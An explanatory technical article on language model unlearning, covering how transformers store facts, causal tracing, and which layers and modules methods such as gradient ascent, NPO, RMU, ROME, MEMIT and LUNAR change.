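# Which layers and modules language model unlearning methods change

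## How language models store facts and what unlearning tries to change

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model without changing the rest of its behaviour. The demand for it in language models comes partly from privacy law, since a model may repeat personal details from its training text, and partly from concern about misuse, since the same text contains facts that would help somebody build a weapon. Retraining from scratch without the offending documents would be sure to work, but it costs far too much for models of the present size. Most methods therefore adjust the finished model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training.

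Those weights are arranged in layers, and each layer contains different kinds of modules. An unlearning method may change some modules a lot and others hardly at all, and the ones it changes may not be the ones that hold the unwanted fact. A fact may not even have a specific location. In *Causal Routing for Unlearning*, Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026) describe the task as removing something "that was never put anywhere in particular". Following one fact through a model helps show what its location could mean.

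### One prompt through the network

Given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a language model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token in a table called the embedding. The model's layers then update the vector at each token position. This vector is called the residual stream and is typically thousands of numbers long. Its value at a given layer is that layer's hidden state.

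A stack of layers then updates the stream. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, or MLP, and both add their output to the stream instead of replacing it. For the token at position $i$ and layer $l$:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $a$ the attention output and $m$ the MLP output. Each block only adds its output to the residual stream, so a change to one layer's output remains there for every later layer unless later outputs cancel it.

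Attention is the only module that moves information between positions. In each of its several heads, the query and key matrices determine how much weight each earlier position receives, and the value and output matrices determine what information the head takes from that position. At the final token, "of", attention can therefore bring in information from the position of "Tower". The MLP works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector at the final position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score for each token in the vocabulary. If the model answers correctly, "Paris" has the highest score.

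### The MLP as a memory

In its original form an MLP has two matrices. The first compares the incoming vector $x$ with several thousand learned patterns, or keys, and a nonlinear function $f$ turns each comparison into a single number, the activation of one neuron. The second matrix holds one vector per neuron. The output is the sum of those vectors, each weighted by its neuron's activation:

$$m = \sum_j c_j v_j, \qquad c_j = f(x \cdot k_j)$$

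The $c_j$ are the coefficients and the $v_j$ the value vectors. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) argued that this is nearly the formula of a key-value memory. To look for the memories, they sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model and showed annotators the 25 training passages that activated each neuron most. The annotators found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron. In the lower layers the pattern was often a shared last word, while in the upper layers it was more often a topic, such as television shows.

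A layer's output typically blends hundreds of value vectors, so deleting one of them does not necessarily delete a fact. Geva and colleagues found that a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least about 68% of cases, the token that the layer's whole output favoured was not the top token of any single value vector in it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, gives a simpler picture of fact storage, in which a single large weight connects a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature to an "in San Francisco" feature.

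Most current models use a gated MLP, which has three matrices. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, introduced the common variant, SwiGLU, and *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the families that adopted it. With $\odot$ for element-by-element multiplication and Swish for a smooth nonlinear function:

$$c = \mathrm{Swish}(xW_{\text{gate}}) \odot (xW_{\text{up}}), \qquad m = cW_{\text{down}}$$

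*Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hong, Zou and colleagues, 2024) applies the key-value reading to LLaMA with one adjustment: the gate and up projections together set the coefficients, and the down projection holds the value vectors. An unlearning method can thus alter what an MLP contributes by changing the value vectors or by changing how strongly the input activates them. It can also change the coefficients indirectly, because they depend on $x$ and so shift whenever an earlier layer has changed the stream, even if every weight in this MLP has stayed the same.

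### Where recall happens

The usual account of factual recall rests largely on a technique called causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed. It requires three runs of the model on the same prompt. In the clean run, the model answers "Paris" and the experimenter records every hidden state. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of "Eiffel Tower", so that the model no longer has a clear subject and the probability of "Paris" drops. The third run has the same noise, but at one position and one layer the experimenter puts the recorded clean state back and lets the rest of the computation proceed. The indirect effect of that state is the probability it recovers:

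$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Paris}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Paris})$$

A large value means that the state carries enough information to recover the answer. The experimenter can also restore only the MLP output or only the attention output to separate the effects of the two modules. The general technique of replacing a hidden state in one run with the state from another is called activation patching.

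Meng and colleagues traced how GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers, processes 1,000 factual statements. They added noise to the embeddings of each statement's subject, then restored individual hidden states to their original values. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring the state at layer 15, at the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, the effect of restoring MLP outputs peaked at 6.6 points, against 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt. They proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall a subject's properties while the model processes the subject's last token, and that attention in higher layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt. They tested this by writing false facts directly into the output matrix of one MLP. The edits carried over best to reworded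 prompts when made at around layer 18. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. If they are right, a search for the one place where a fact is stored is unlikely to succeed.

A second line of evidence comes from blocking parts of the computation. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) applied the unembedding to intermediate hidden states (the logit lens) and counted how many of the top 50 tokens were words associated with the subject on Wikipedia. They then set the output of one kind of module to zero at the subject's last token, for ten layers at a time. In GPT-2, removing the early MLP outputs cut the share of related words by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for attention outputs. So at the position of "Tower", the early MLPs add many attributes, including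 the city.

The rest of the prompt determines which attribute the model retrieves. Information from "is in the city of" reaches the final position first, and attention in the upper layers then extracts the matching attribute from the subject's vector. For GPT-2, the eventual answer was the top token of at least one attention update to the final position in 68.2% of queries, and of at least one MLP update in 31.3%. Later work calls the two stages fact lookup and attribute extraction. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) identified both in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B.

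This account is approximate, and some of the evidence for that comes from the same experiments. Geva and colleagues found that in 30.2% of GPT-2's extraction events, an attention head's weights linked the subject to the attribute. These links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in the upper half of the network. Part of the fact therefore seems to be stored in the attention heads, which this account treats as only retrieving it.

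The roles of attention and MLP layers also vary between model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tracing on 17 models. GPT models and most LLaMA models fitted the early-MLP account. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect. But when Choe and colleagues froze the most influential attention layers of Qwen-2.5-1.5B in their corrupted state, the effect shrank by only 8%, compared with 84% for the MLP layers. They suspect that information took other routes through attention, and attention's contribution reappeared when they blocked its outputs entirely. This suggests that early attention works alongside the MLPs in these models rather than replacing them. Tracing identifies states that suffice to restore an answer, and researchers dispute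 whether that is a good guide to which weights to edit.

### The unlearning task

An unlearning algorithm takes a model's weights and a forget set, the data whose influence it should remove, and produces new weights. *ZeroUnlearn* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) states two requirements: the new model should no longer show knowledge of the forget set, and it should perform about as well as before on everything else. Many methods also use a retain set, data on which the model's behaviour should stay the same.

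The natural reference for successful unlearning is the retain model, which is trained without the forget set. An ideal method would make the full model, which is trained on all the data, indistinguishable from the retain model. This requires more than stopping the model from giving the true answer, because a method also fails if it makes that answer far less probable than it is under the retain model. The usual comparisons concern outputs, though, and two models can give the same answers with quite different internals.

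*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is one of two benchmarks that recur in this research. It contains 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers first fine-tune a model on all the pairs, and the unlearning method must then remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors and keep the others. Because the authors are invented, it takes little compute to make a retain model, which is fine-tuned only on the authors to be kept.

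*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which tests hazardous knowledge with four-choice questions. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) counts about 1,270 questions in biology, 1,990 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. A good unlearning method lowers accuracy on these questions while accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, stays the same.

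Models learn the TOFU facts in a short round of fine-tuning at the end of training, whereas WMDP concerns knowledge from pretraining, so the two kinds of knowledge may not be stored in the same weights.

The main families of method are these:

- Gradient ascent raises the model's prediction loss on the forget set, and gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set.
- Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a bounded relative of gradient ascent, whose push weakens as the forget answers become unlikely.
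- Other preference methods, including direct preference optimization (DPO), train the model towards a substitute reply such as "I do not know the answer".
- Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the hidden states for forget text towards a random vector at one chosen layer.
- Task-vector methods fine-tune a copy of the model on the forget set and subtract the resulting change from the original weights.
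- Editing methods calculate a new MLP output matrix that sends the subject to a neutral result; Lin and colleagues use an end-of-text marker.
- Localized methods first select certain components or weights, and then let one of the other objectives change only those.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) also includes methods that act on a model's inputs and outputs. These methods can leave the weights unchanged.

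### Three meanings of "modified"

The claim that unlearning modifies a model's late layers can mean that the weights in those layers changed, that their activations changed, or that the change in those layers causes the forgetting. Each of these can be true of a different set of layers in the same model.

Suppose a model has three layers with one weight each. Layers 1 and 2 both multiply a fixed signal for "Eiffel Tower", equal to 1, by their weight, which is also 1. Layer 1 adds its result to a part of the residual stream that doesn't affect the answer, and layer 2 adds its result to the score for "Paris". Layer 3 multiplies that score by 4 and adds the product to it. "Paris" then scores 1 + 4 = 5, and the model answers "Paris" because a rival city scores only 2. If unlearning raises the weight in layer 1 to 4, lowers the weight in layer 2 to 0, and leaves layer 3 alone, the score for "Paris"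 falls to 0.

| Layer | Weight, before and after | Output, before and after | "Paris" score with the old weight back | "Paris" score with the old output back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 → 4 | 1 → 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 → 4 | 4 → 0 | 0 | 4 |

Layer 1 has the largest weight change, but that change does not affect the answer. Layer 3 has the largest change in output, although its weight did not change. Layer 2 has the smallest change in output but causes all of the forgetting. Parameter restoration shows this, because putting back layer 2's original weight brings back the full score.

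In the last column, patching the old output into layer 3 raises the score to 4, enough to beat the rival, even though unlearning did not change that layer. This happens because the old output already includes the effects of the old layer 2. A successful activation patch therefore shows that the answer passes through the patched location, but a further experiment is needed to show that unlearning changed the weights there.

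*Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the query, key and value matrices change more in deeper layers of a Llama-3.2 1B model that unlearned 1% of TOFU. This result alone doesn't show which of the changes cause the forgetting.

To find which changes cause unlearning, Hong and colleagues unlearned well-known concepts from LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B with DPO and gradient difference, then restored parts of the original models. They scored recovery on a scale where 1 means the original outputs returned. Restoring the value vectors five layers at a time gave scores below 0.001, whichever layers they restored. Restoring the coefficients in only the last two or three layers gave scores of 0.8 or more. The unembedding, which comes after all of these layers, had barely changed, with a cosine similarity above 0.999 to the original.

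The result is strong evidence that no single stretch of layers suppressed the answers through its value vectors. It is weaker evidence that the decisive weight changes were in the last layers. Value vectors are weights, but coefficients are activations, so coefficients in late layers can change because of weight changes in earlier layers. Hong and colleagues found that restoring the attention states also helped restore the coefficients of the final MLPs.

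## How the loss and the trainable weights limit where an update can land

The restoration experiments of Hong and colleagues did not establish which weight changes altered the coefficients in the last layers. An unlearning method's design alone rules out some possibilities, because a weight can change during training only if the loss depends on it and the designer has left it trainable. The optimizer, which turns gradients into weight changes, then determines how far the weight moves. Editing methods mostly bypass this process because the designer picks the matrices and a formula supplies their new weights.

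### Where the loss sits

A weight's gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. If a method computes its loss from the hidden state at layer $k$, later layers run after that state is computed, so their weights don't affect the loss and their gradient is exactly zero. If $k$ is 7 in a 32-layer model, layers 8 to 32 keep their original weights, though their activations still change because their inputs do. The unembedding also keeps its weights, unless the model uses the same matrix for the embedding. In that case, the loss at layer 7 depends on the shared matrix, and training it would change both the embedding and the unembedding.

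A loss on the model's output reaches every layer and the unembedding. The residual stream makes this easy. Let $\delta^{(l)}$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden states at layer $l$, and $J_l$ the matrix of derivatives of what layer $l$ adds, with respect to its input. Then

$$\delta^{(l-1)} = \delta^{(l)} + J_l^{\top}\delta^{(l)}$$

The first term passes down unchanged. Early layers therefore receive a training signal even where the modules above them contribute little.

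Most unlearning methods use a loss on the model's outputs. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) describes nine training-based methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO, and only one of the nine, RMU, works on hidden states.

The retain term can cause updates in layers that the forgetting loss does not reach. *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) computes the forgetting loss at a layer chosen separately for each input, so its gradient reaches only that layer and the ones below it. The retain term penalizes changes to the hidden states of retain data, averaged over all layers, so it sends gradient to the upper layers too. At the first step the model has not yet changed, so the retain term and its gradient are both zero. The upper layers start to change only after updates to lower layers have changed the hidden states of retain data.

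### Which weights may train

The designer chooses which weights to train from those that receive a gradient from the loss. Freezing a layer fixes only that layer's weights. The layers below it can still change, because the gradient passes through the frozen weights.

Full fine-tuning leaves every weight trainable. A common cheaper option is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes a matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds:

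$$W' = W + BA$$

For an $m \times n$ matrix $W$, $B$ is $m \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times n$, where the rank $r$ is small. In Llama2-7B, an MLP's down projection has 4,096 × 11,008 entries, or about 45 million. A rank-8 adapter trains about 121,000 numbers instead. The product $BA$ can still change every entry of $W$, but its low rank limits the patterns that the change can take.

The designer also chooses the target modules, which are the matrices that receive adapters. If only the query and value matrices have adapters, no MLP weight can change, whatever the forget set contains. Adapters on only the down projections can change the value vectors but not the gate and up projections, so the coefficients can change only if the MLP's inputs do.

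Adapters can also be confined to certain layers. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, built test models with personal details planted in known weights, none of them in the last two layers. They then taught the models to answer questions by training adapters in only those two layers, which left the weights holding the personal details unchanged.

The same objective can therefore act on different weights in different experiments, or within one paper. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) used gradient ascent to make models less sure of easy science questions. They trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but used LoRA for gemma-3-12b-it and phi-4. Any differences in where gradient ascent changed these models would partly reflect the choice of trainable weights.

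### How the optimizer sizes the steps

Plain gradient descent moves each weight by the learning rate $\eta$ times its gradient, so weights with larger gradients move further. Most language model training uses Adam or a close relative, which rescales the step for every weight separately. Adam keeps a running average $\hat m$ of the weight's gradient and another, $\hat v$, of the gradient's square:

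$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon}$$

If the gradient stays constant at $g$, then $\hat m = g$ and $\sqrt{\hat v} = |g|$. Their ratio is 1 or −1, so the weight moves by about $\eta$ per step whatever the size of $g$. The constant $\epsilon$, usually $10^{-8}$, matters only for gradients about that small.

In an example with invented gradients, the weights have a typical size of 0.02 and training runs for 60 steps. The gradient is steady throughout and ten times larger in a late layer than in an early one.

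| Optimizer and learning rate | Change in early layer (gradient 0.001) | Change in late layer (gradient 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent, $10^{-3}$ | 0.00006, or 0.3% | 0.0006, or 3% |
| Adam, $10^{-5}$ | 0.0006, or 3% | 0.0006, or 3% |

Under plain gradient descent, the late layer changes ten times as much as the other layer. Under Adam, both layers change by 60 × $10^{-5}$, which is 3% of a typical weight, despite the tenfold difference in their gradients.

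Real gradients vary from batch to batch, and under Adam a weight's net movement depends on how consistent its gradient is. If the gradient's sign flipped at random, most of the 60 steps would cancel, and the net movement would be closer to $\sqrt{60}$ steps than 60, or about 0.4% of the weight. A layer that changes more than its neighbours under Adam may therefore have received a steadier gradient rather than a larger one. Neither a steadier nor a larger gradient shows that the layer stores the fact.

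### Editing by formula

The editing methods used for unlearning come from research on replacing one fact with another. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues, 2026) uses "Unknown" as the neutral replacement.

The simplest of the main methods is rank-one model editing, or ROME, with which Meng and colleagues wrote false facts into GPT-2 XL. ROME treats the output matrix $W$ of one MLP as a memory that maps keys to values. The key here is the full set of coefficients at the subject's last token, and the value is the MLP's whole output, not the vector of a single neuron. The edit has three steps:

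1. Compute a key $k_*$ for the subject, averaged over texts that place different random words before it.
2. Search for an output vector $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer when it replaces the MLP's output. This step uses gradient descent on the model's output loss, but it adjusts only the vector and no weights.
3. Change $W$ so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

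Multiplying the new matrix by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$ summarizes the keys that Wikipedia text produces, and its inverse shifts the change away from the directions most common in those keys.

ROME computes its loss at the model's output but changes only one matrix, because the designer selected that matrix beforehand. Meng and colleagues chose layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, where the MLP effect in their tracing was centred. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) gives layer 6 as the default for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, also based on tracing.

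The layer that works best also depends on the update rule. For comparison with ROME, Meng and colleagues trained a single MLP output matrix with Adam and searched for the best layer. They found layer 1 in GPT-2 XL and layer 21 in GPT-J, both far from the layers ROME edits. When they also limited how far each weight could move, layer 0 was best in both models. These results are hard to explain if the best layer to edit is simply the one that holds the fact.

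Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, 2022) extended ROME to edit thousands of facts at once. Their method, MEMIT, rewrites the MLP output matrices of several adjacent layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). They chose this range by tracing the model with its MLPs disabled. Disabling the MLPs greatly reduced the effect of restoring hidden states up to layer 8, but made less difference for later ones.

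MEMIT first finds the hidden state $z$ that would yield the new answer if it appeared at the last edited layer, $L$. It then closes the gap between $z$ and the current state $h^{(L)}$ one layer at a time, starting from the lowest. Layer $l$ aims to add

$$r^{(l)} = \frac{z - h^{(L)}}{L - l + 1}$$

In GPT-J, the algorithm computes an update to layer 3 that is meant to close a sixth of the gap. It then runs the model again and computes an update to layer 4 that is meant to close a fifth of the remaining gap, and so on until layer 8, where the update is meant to close all of it. If every addition arrived intact, each layer would supply a sixth of the original gap. If only half of layer 3's share arrived, eleven twelfths of the gap would remain, and the update to layer 4 would be meant to close slightly more than a sixth of the original gap.

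Each layer's weight change comes from a least-squares formula:

$$\Delta = RK_1^{\top}\left(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the keys of the facts to edit, and the columns of $R$ are the additions the layer should make for them. $C_0$ represents the keys of existing knowledge, with a weight that the designer sets. The formula balances new associations against old ones, so the layer doesn't make those additions exactly. *Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the equal split also doesn't account for how later attention and MLP blocks respond to each edit, so a single pass often falls short of $z$.

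MEMIT can edit far more facts than ROME. After 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, the model gave the new answer for 96.7% of them, compared with 21.0% when Meng and colleagues applied ROME one fact at a time. MEMIT both spreads its edits over several layers and solves for all the facts together, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the spreading helped.

Han and colleagues adapt the same formula to remove everything a model knows about a person or other entity. They collect facts about the entity from Wikidata, paraphrase them, and compute a change to the hidden state for each prompt. Changes computed separately can conflict and leave some of the facts in place, so they add a penalty that pulls the resulting states towards their average. They then spread the change over the MLP output matrices of several layers.

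AlphaEdit restricts the direction of the change within each matrix. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, collect keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts in a matrix $K_0$ and construct a projection $P$ for which $PK_0$ is zero. Adding $\Delta P$ to $W$ then leaves the outputs for those keys unchanged:

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

In practice the protection is approximate, because $P$ also keeps directions in which the Wikipedia keys have very small components. The projection does not affect which layers change. Fang and colleagues edit layers 13 to 17 in GPT-2 XL, 3 to 8 in GPT-J and 4 to 8 in Llama3-8B. When Boglioni and colleagues tested AlphaEdit on their own models, they reused the early-to-middle range from this earlier work without new tracing. AlphaEdit's edits were poorly targeted to the planted weights.

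Even with edits this confined, the largest change in activations can occur in modules that were not edited. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) measured how much each module contributed to the answer after MEMIT had edited layers 4 to 8. The MLP contributions in those layers hardly differed from the original model's, but attention contributions rose sharply in layers 17 to 22, whose weights MEMIT had not changed.

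### LUNAR's single matrix

LUNAR, from Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, trains one down projection at one layer and freezes the rest of the model. It aims to make the model decline questions about the forget set in a natural way, as it already declines some other questions. Shen and colleagues record the MLP output at the chosen layer for two sets of prompts: the forget questions, and reference prompts that the model refuses or can't answer, such as questions about imaginary countries. The difference between the two averages is the redirection vector:

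$$r = \bar a_{\text{reference}} - \bar a_{\text{forget}}$$

Training then moves the MLP's output for each forget question from $a$ to $a + r$ and keeps the outputs for retain data unchanged. Because the loss is computed directly on the output of the trained matrix, this is ordinary linear regression. It has an exact solution of much the same form as MEMIT's, but Shen and colleagues use gradient descent because it takes less computation.

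They score each candidate layer by how closely the model's replies resemble a suitable apology for lacking the information, minus how closely the replies resemble irrelevant excuses, such as that the question is harmful. They pick the layer with the highest score. That layer is a good place to trigger a refusal, but the procedure doesn't test whether the model recalls the facts there.

LUNAR changes only one matrix and takes much larger steps than gradient ascent. On PISTOL, a set of questions about invented contracts, Shen and colleagues settled on a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for gradient ascent in Llama2-7B and $10^{-2}$ for LUNAR, 500 times as much. They expected large changes to survive quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits and can undo the small, widespread changes of other methods. In the earlier illustration, 16 evenly spaced levels cover the range from −0.06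 to 0.06, so they are 0.008 apart, and a change of 0.0006 would leave most weights rounding to the same level as before.

Shen and colleagues tested this on a version of LUNAR that edits several layers (three in Llama2-7B). They scored each reply by the share of the correct answer's words it contained. After 4-bit quantization, the score on the forget set rose from 0.007 to 0.167 in Llama2-7B, stayed at 0.060 in Gemma-7B and fell from 0.012 to zero in Qwen2-7B. Skipping the edited layers raised the score to between 0.115 and 0.150. They attribute the rise in Llama2-7B mostly to chance word matches and lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers.

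### Default locations compared

The loss and the choice of trainable weights together limit which weights the training methods in this table can update. For the editing methods, the only limit is the choice of matrices to edit.

| Method | Where the loss sits | Weights that may change | Weights that cannot change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO | Model's output | All weights with full fine-tuning; only the target modules with LoRA | None with full fine-tuning; every matrix without an adapter with LoRA |
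| RMU | Hidden state at the target layer | Selected weights in a few layers, ending at the target layer | All layers above the target layer, and the unembedding |
| LUNAR | MLP output at one selected layer | That layer's down projection, or those of several layers in a variant | Everything else |
| ROME | Model's output, used only to find the new value | One MLP output matrix: layer 18 in GPT-2 XL, layer 6 in GPT-J | Everything else |
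| MEMIT | Model's output, used only to find the new hidden state | MLP output matrices in a range of layers: 3–8 in GPT-J | Everything else |
| AlphaEdit | As in MEMIT | MLP output matrices: layers 13–17 in GPT-2 XL, 3–8 in GPT-J, 4–8 in Llama3-8B | Everything else |

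## Gradient ascent and NPO: how far changes concentrate in late layers

Full fine-tuning with gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO or SimNPO can change every weight in a model, so the design of these methods doesn't determine which layers change most. Two studies from 2026 found the largest changes in late layers, while an earlier analysis of gradients found the strongest effects in early ones. The studies measured different quantities, and the two from 2026 mainly used losses that also train the model to refuse.

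### The four losses

Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the answer $y$ after the prompt $x$. Ordinary training minimizes the prediction loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Gradient ascent minimizes the same quantity with its sign reversed, averaged over the forget set $D_f$:

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

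Gradient difference adds the ordinary loss on the retain set $D_r$, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$:

$$L_{\text{GD}} = L_{\text{GA}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The log-probability of the forget text has no lower limit, so gradient ascent can keep lowering its loss throughout training. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) showed how quickly this ruins a model. When Llama-2-7B-chat unlearned 1% of the TOFU authors, it came closest to the retain model at the sixth gradient step and then got drastically worse, even with a retain loss.

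Their alternative, NPO, has a loss that cannot fall below zero:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that the designer sets. The gradient is that of gradient ascent, with each answer's contribution multiplied by a weighting term:

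$$w = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

At the start, the two models are identical and $w$ is 1. Once an answer's probability has fallen to a thousandth of its original value, $w$ is 0.002 for $\beta = 1$, but still 0.67 for $\beta = 0.1$. In the limit as $\beta$ approaches zero, $w$ stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. For a simple logistic regression model, Zhang and colleagues proved that the weights drift from their starting values in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

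Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, object that NPO's comparison with the reference model spreads the effort badly. Every answer starts with the same weight, however well the model knows it. Their method, SimNPO, drops the reference model and adjusts for the answer's length in tokens, $|y|$. In its simplest form the loss is

$$L_{\text{SimNPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta/|y|}\right)\right]$$

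and the weighting term becomes

$$w = \frac{1}{|y|} \cdot \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta/|y|}}{1 + \pi_\theta^{\beta/|y|}}$$

With $\beta = 1$, an answer whose tokens have a geometric mean probability of 0.9 starts with a weight of 0.95 before the division by length. If the mean is 0.5, the starting weight is 0.67.

All four losses depend on the weights only through the model's output probabilities. Any change that makes the forget answers less likely therefore lowers the forgetting loss, whether it removes the fact from an early MLP or cancels the answer's score in the last layers.

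### The gradient at the unembedding

The calculation is simplest for a single forget token $y$. Let $h$ be the final hidden state after normalization, and $u_k$ the row of the unembedding that belongs to vocabulary token $k$. That token's score is $z_k = u_k \cdot h$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \log p_y = z_y - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

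Differentiating $\log p_y$ with respect to a score gives $1 - p_y$ for the forget token and $-p_k$ for every other token. Each score depends on its own row through $h$, so

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{GA}}}{\partial u_k} = \left(\mathbf{1}[k = y] - p_k\right) h$$

where $\mathbf{1}[k = y]$ is 1 for the forget token and 0 otherwise. The gradient is the prediction error times the final hidden state. A step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ moves $u_y$ directly away from $h$. Through this row alone, the score of $y$ falls by $\eta(1 - p_y)\lVert h \rVert^2$.

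The error is 0.05 when the model gives the forget token a probability of 0.95, and 0.99 when the probability has dropped to 0.01. Ordinary training reduces this error towards zero, but gradient ascent increases it, so the gradient on $u_y$ stays near full strength long after the model has stopped giving the answer. NPO multiplies the same gradient by the factor $w$, which shrinks as the answer becomes unlikely.

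The layers below receive the gradient with respect to $h$:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{GA}}}{\partial h} = u_y - \sum_k p_k u_k$$

This vector points towards the forget token and away from the tokens the model currently predicts. A late MLP or attention block can lower the loss by adding a small amount of the opposite vector to the residual stream, and few layers follow that could alter or cancel the addition. An early layer's output passes through many more modules before it affects the score, so its effect is harder to keep specific to one answer. Suppression near the output is therefore an easy way to lower these losses, but the early layers still receive a gradient and may also help lower the loss.

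A retain loss discourages that suppression in the unembedding. The step that lowered the score of $y$ for the forget prompt also lowers it for any other prompt, by $\eta(1 - p_y)\,h \cdot h'$, where $h'$ is the other prompt's final state. If the two states have equal lengths and a cosine similarity of 0.8, the score falls 80% as much for the other prompt. Lowering the score of "Paris" after the Eiffel Tower prompt could then also lower its score after "The capital of France is". Changes to a late MLP can be more selective, because its neurons respond to only some inputs.

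### Larger weight changes in late attention layers

In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured how much the weights changed in each layer of three vision-language models (LLaVA-1.5-7B, InstructBLIP-7B and IDEFICS-9B). The forget set paired harmful requests with harmful replies, so unlearning targeted a kind of behaviour more than a set of facts.

Their loss combined three terms:

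- gradient ascent on the harmful replies, with a weight of 0.5
- ordinary training on a fixed refusal to the same requests, with a weight of 1
- a penalty for changed predictions on harmless inputs, also with a weight of 1.

They trained only rank-32 LoRA adapters on the attention projections of the language model. For each layer, they summed the sizes of the adapters' additions $BA$, each multiplied by a constant $s$:

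$$\Delta_l = \sum_{\text{adapters in } l} s\,\lVert BA \rVert_F$$

The norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Layers 24 to 31, the last eight layers of a 32-layer language model, received disproportionately large updates in all three models. Unlearning from text and unlearning from images gave similar profiles across the layers, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.71.

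This fits the Llama-3.2 1B model mentioned earlier, whose query, key and value matrices also changed more in deeper layers. But Balaji and colleagues put no adapters on the MLPs or the unembedding, so their measurement can't show how an unrestricted update would divide between modules. Their loss also rewarded one particular refusal, and the late layers may have changed mostly to produce it. They didn't reverse the late updates to see whether the harmful replies returned. They also used an Adam-family optimizer, with which a large net change may reflect only a steady gradient.

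### Hidden states that diverge late

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, trained all the weights and looked at activations. They translated TOFU from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on TOFU's fictional authors, and then unlearned 1% of them. Their main method was DPO, which trained the model to prefer replies such as "I'm not sure" to the true answer. A penalty on the retain set discouraged other changes.

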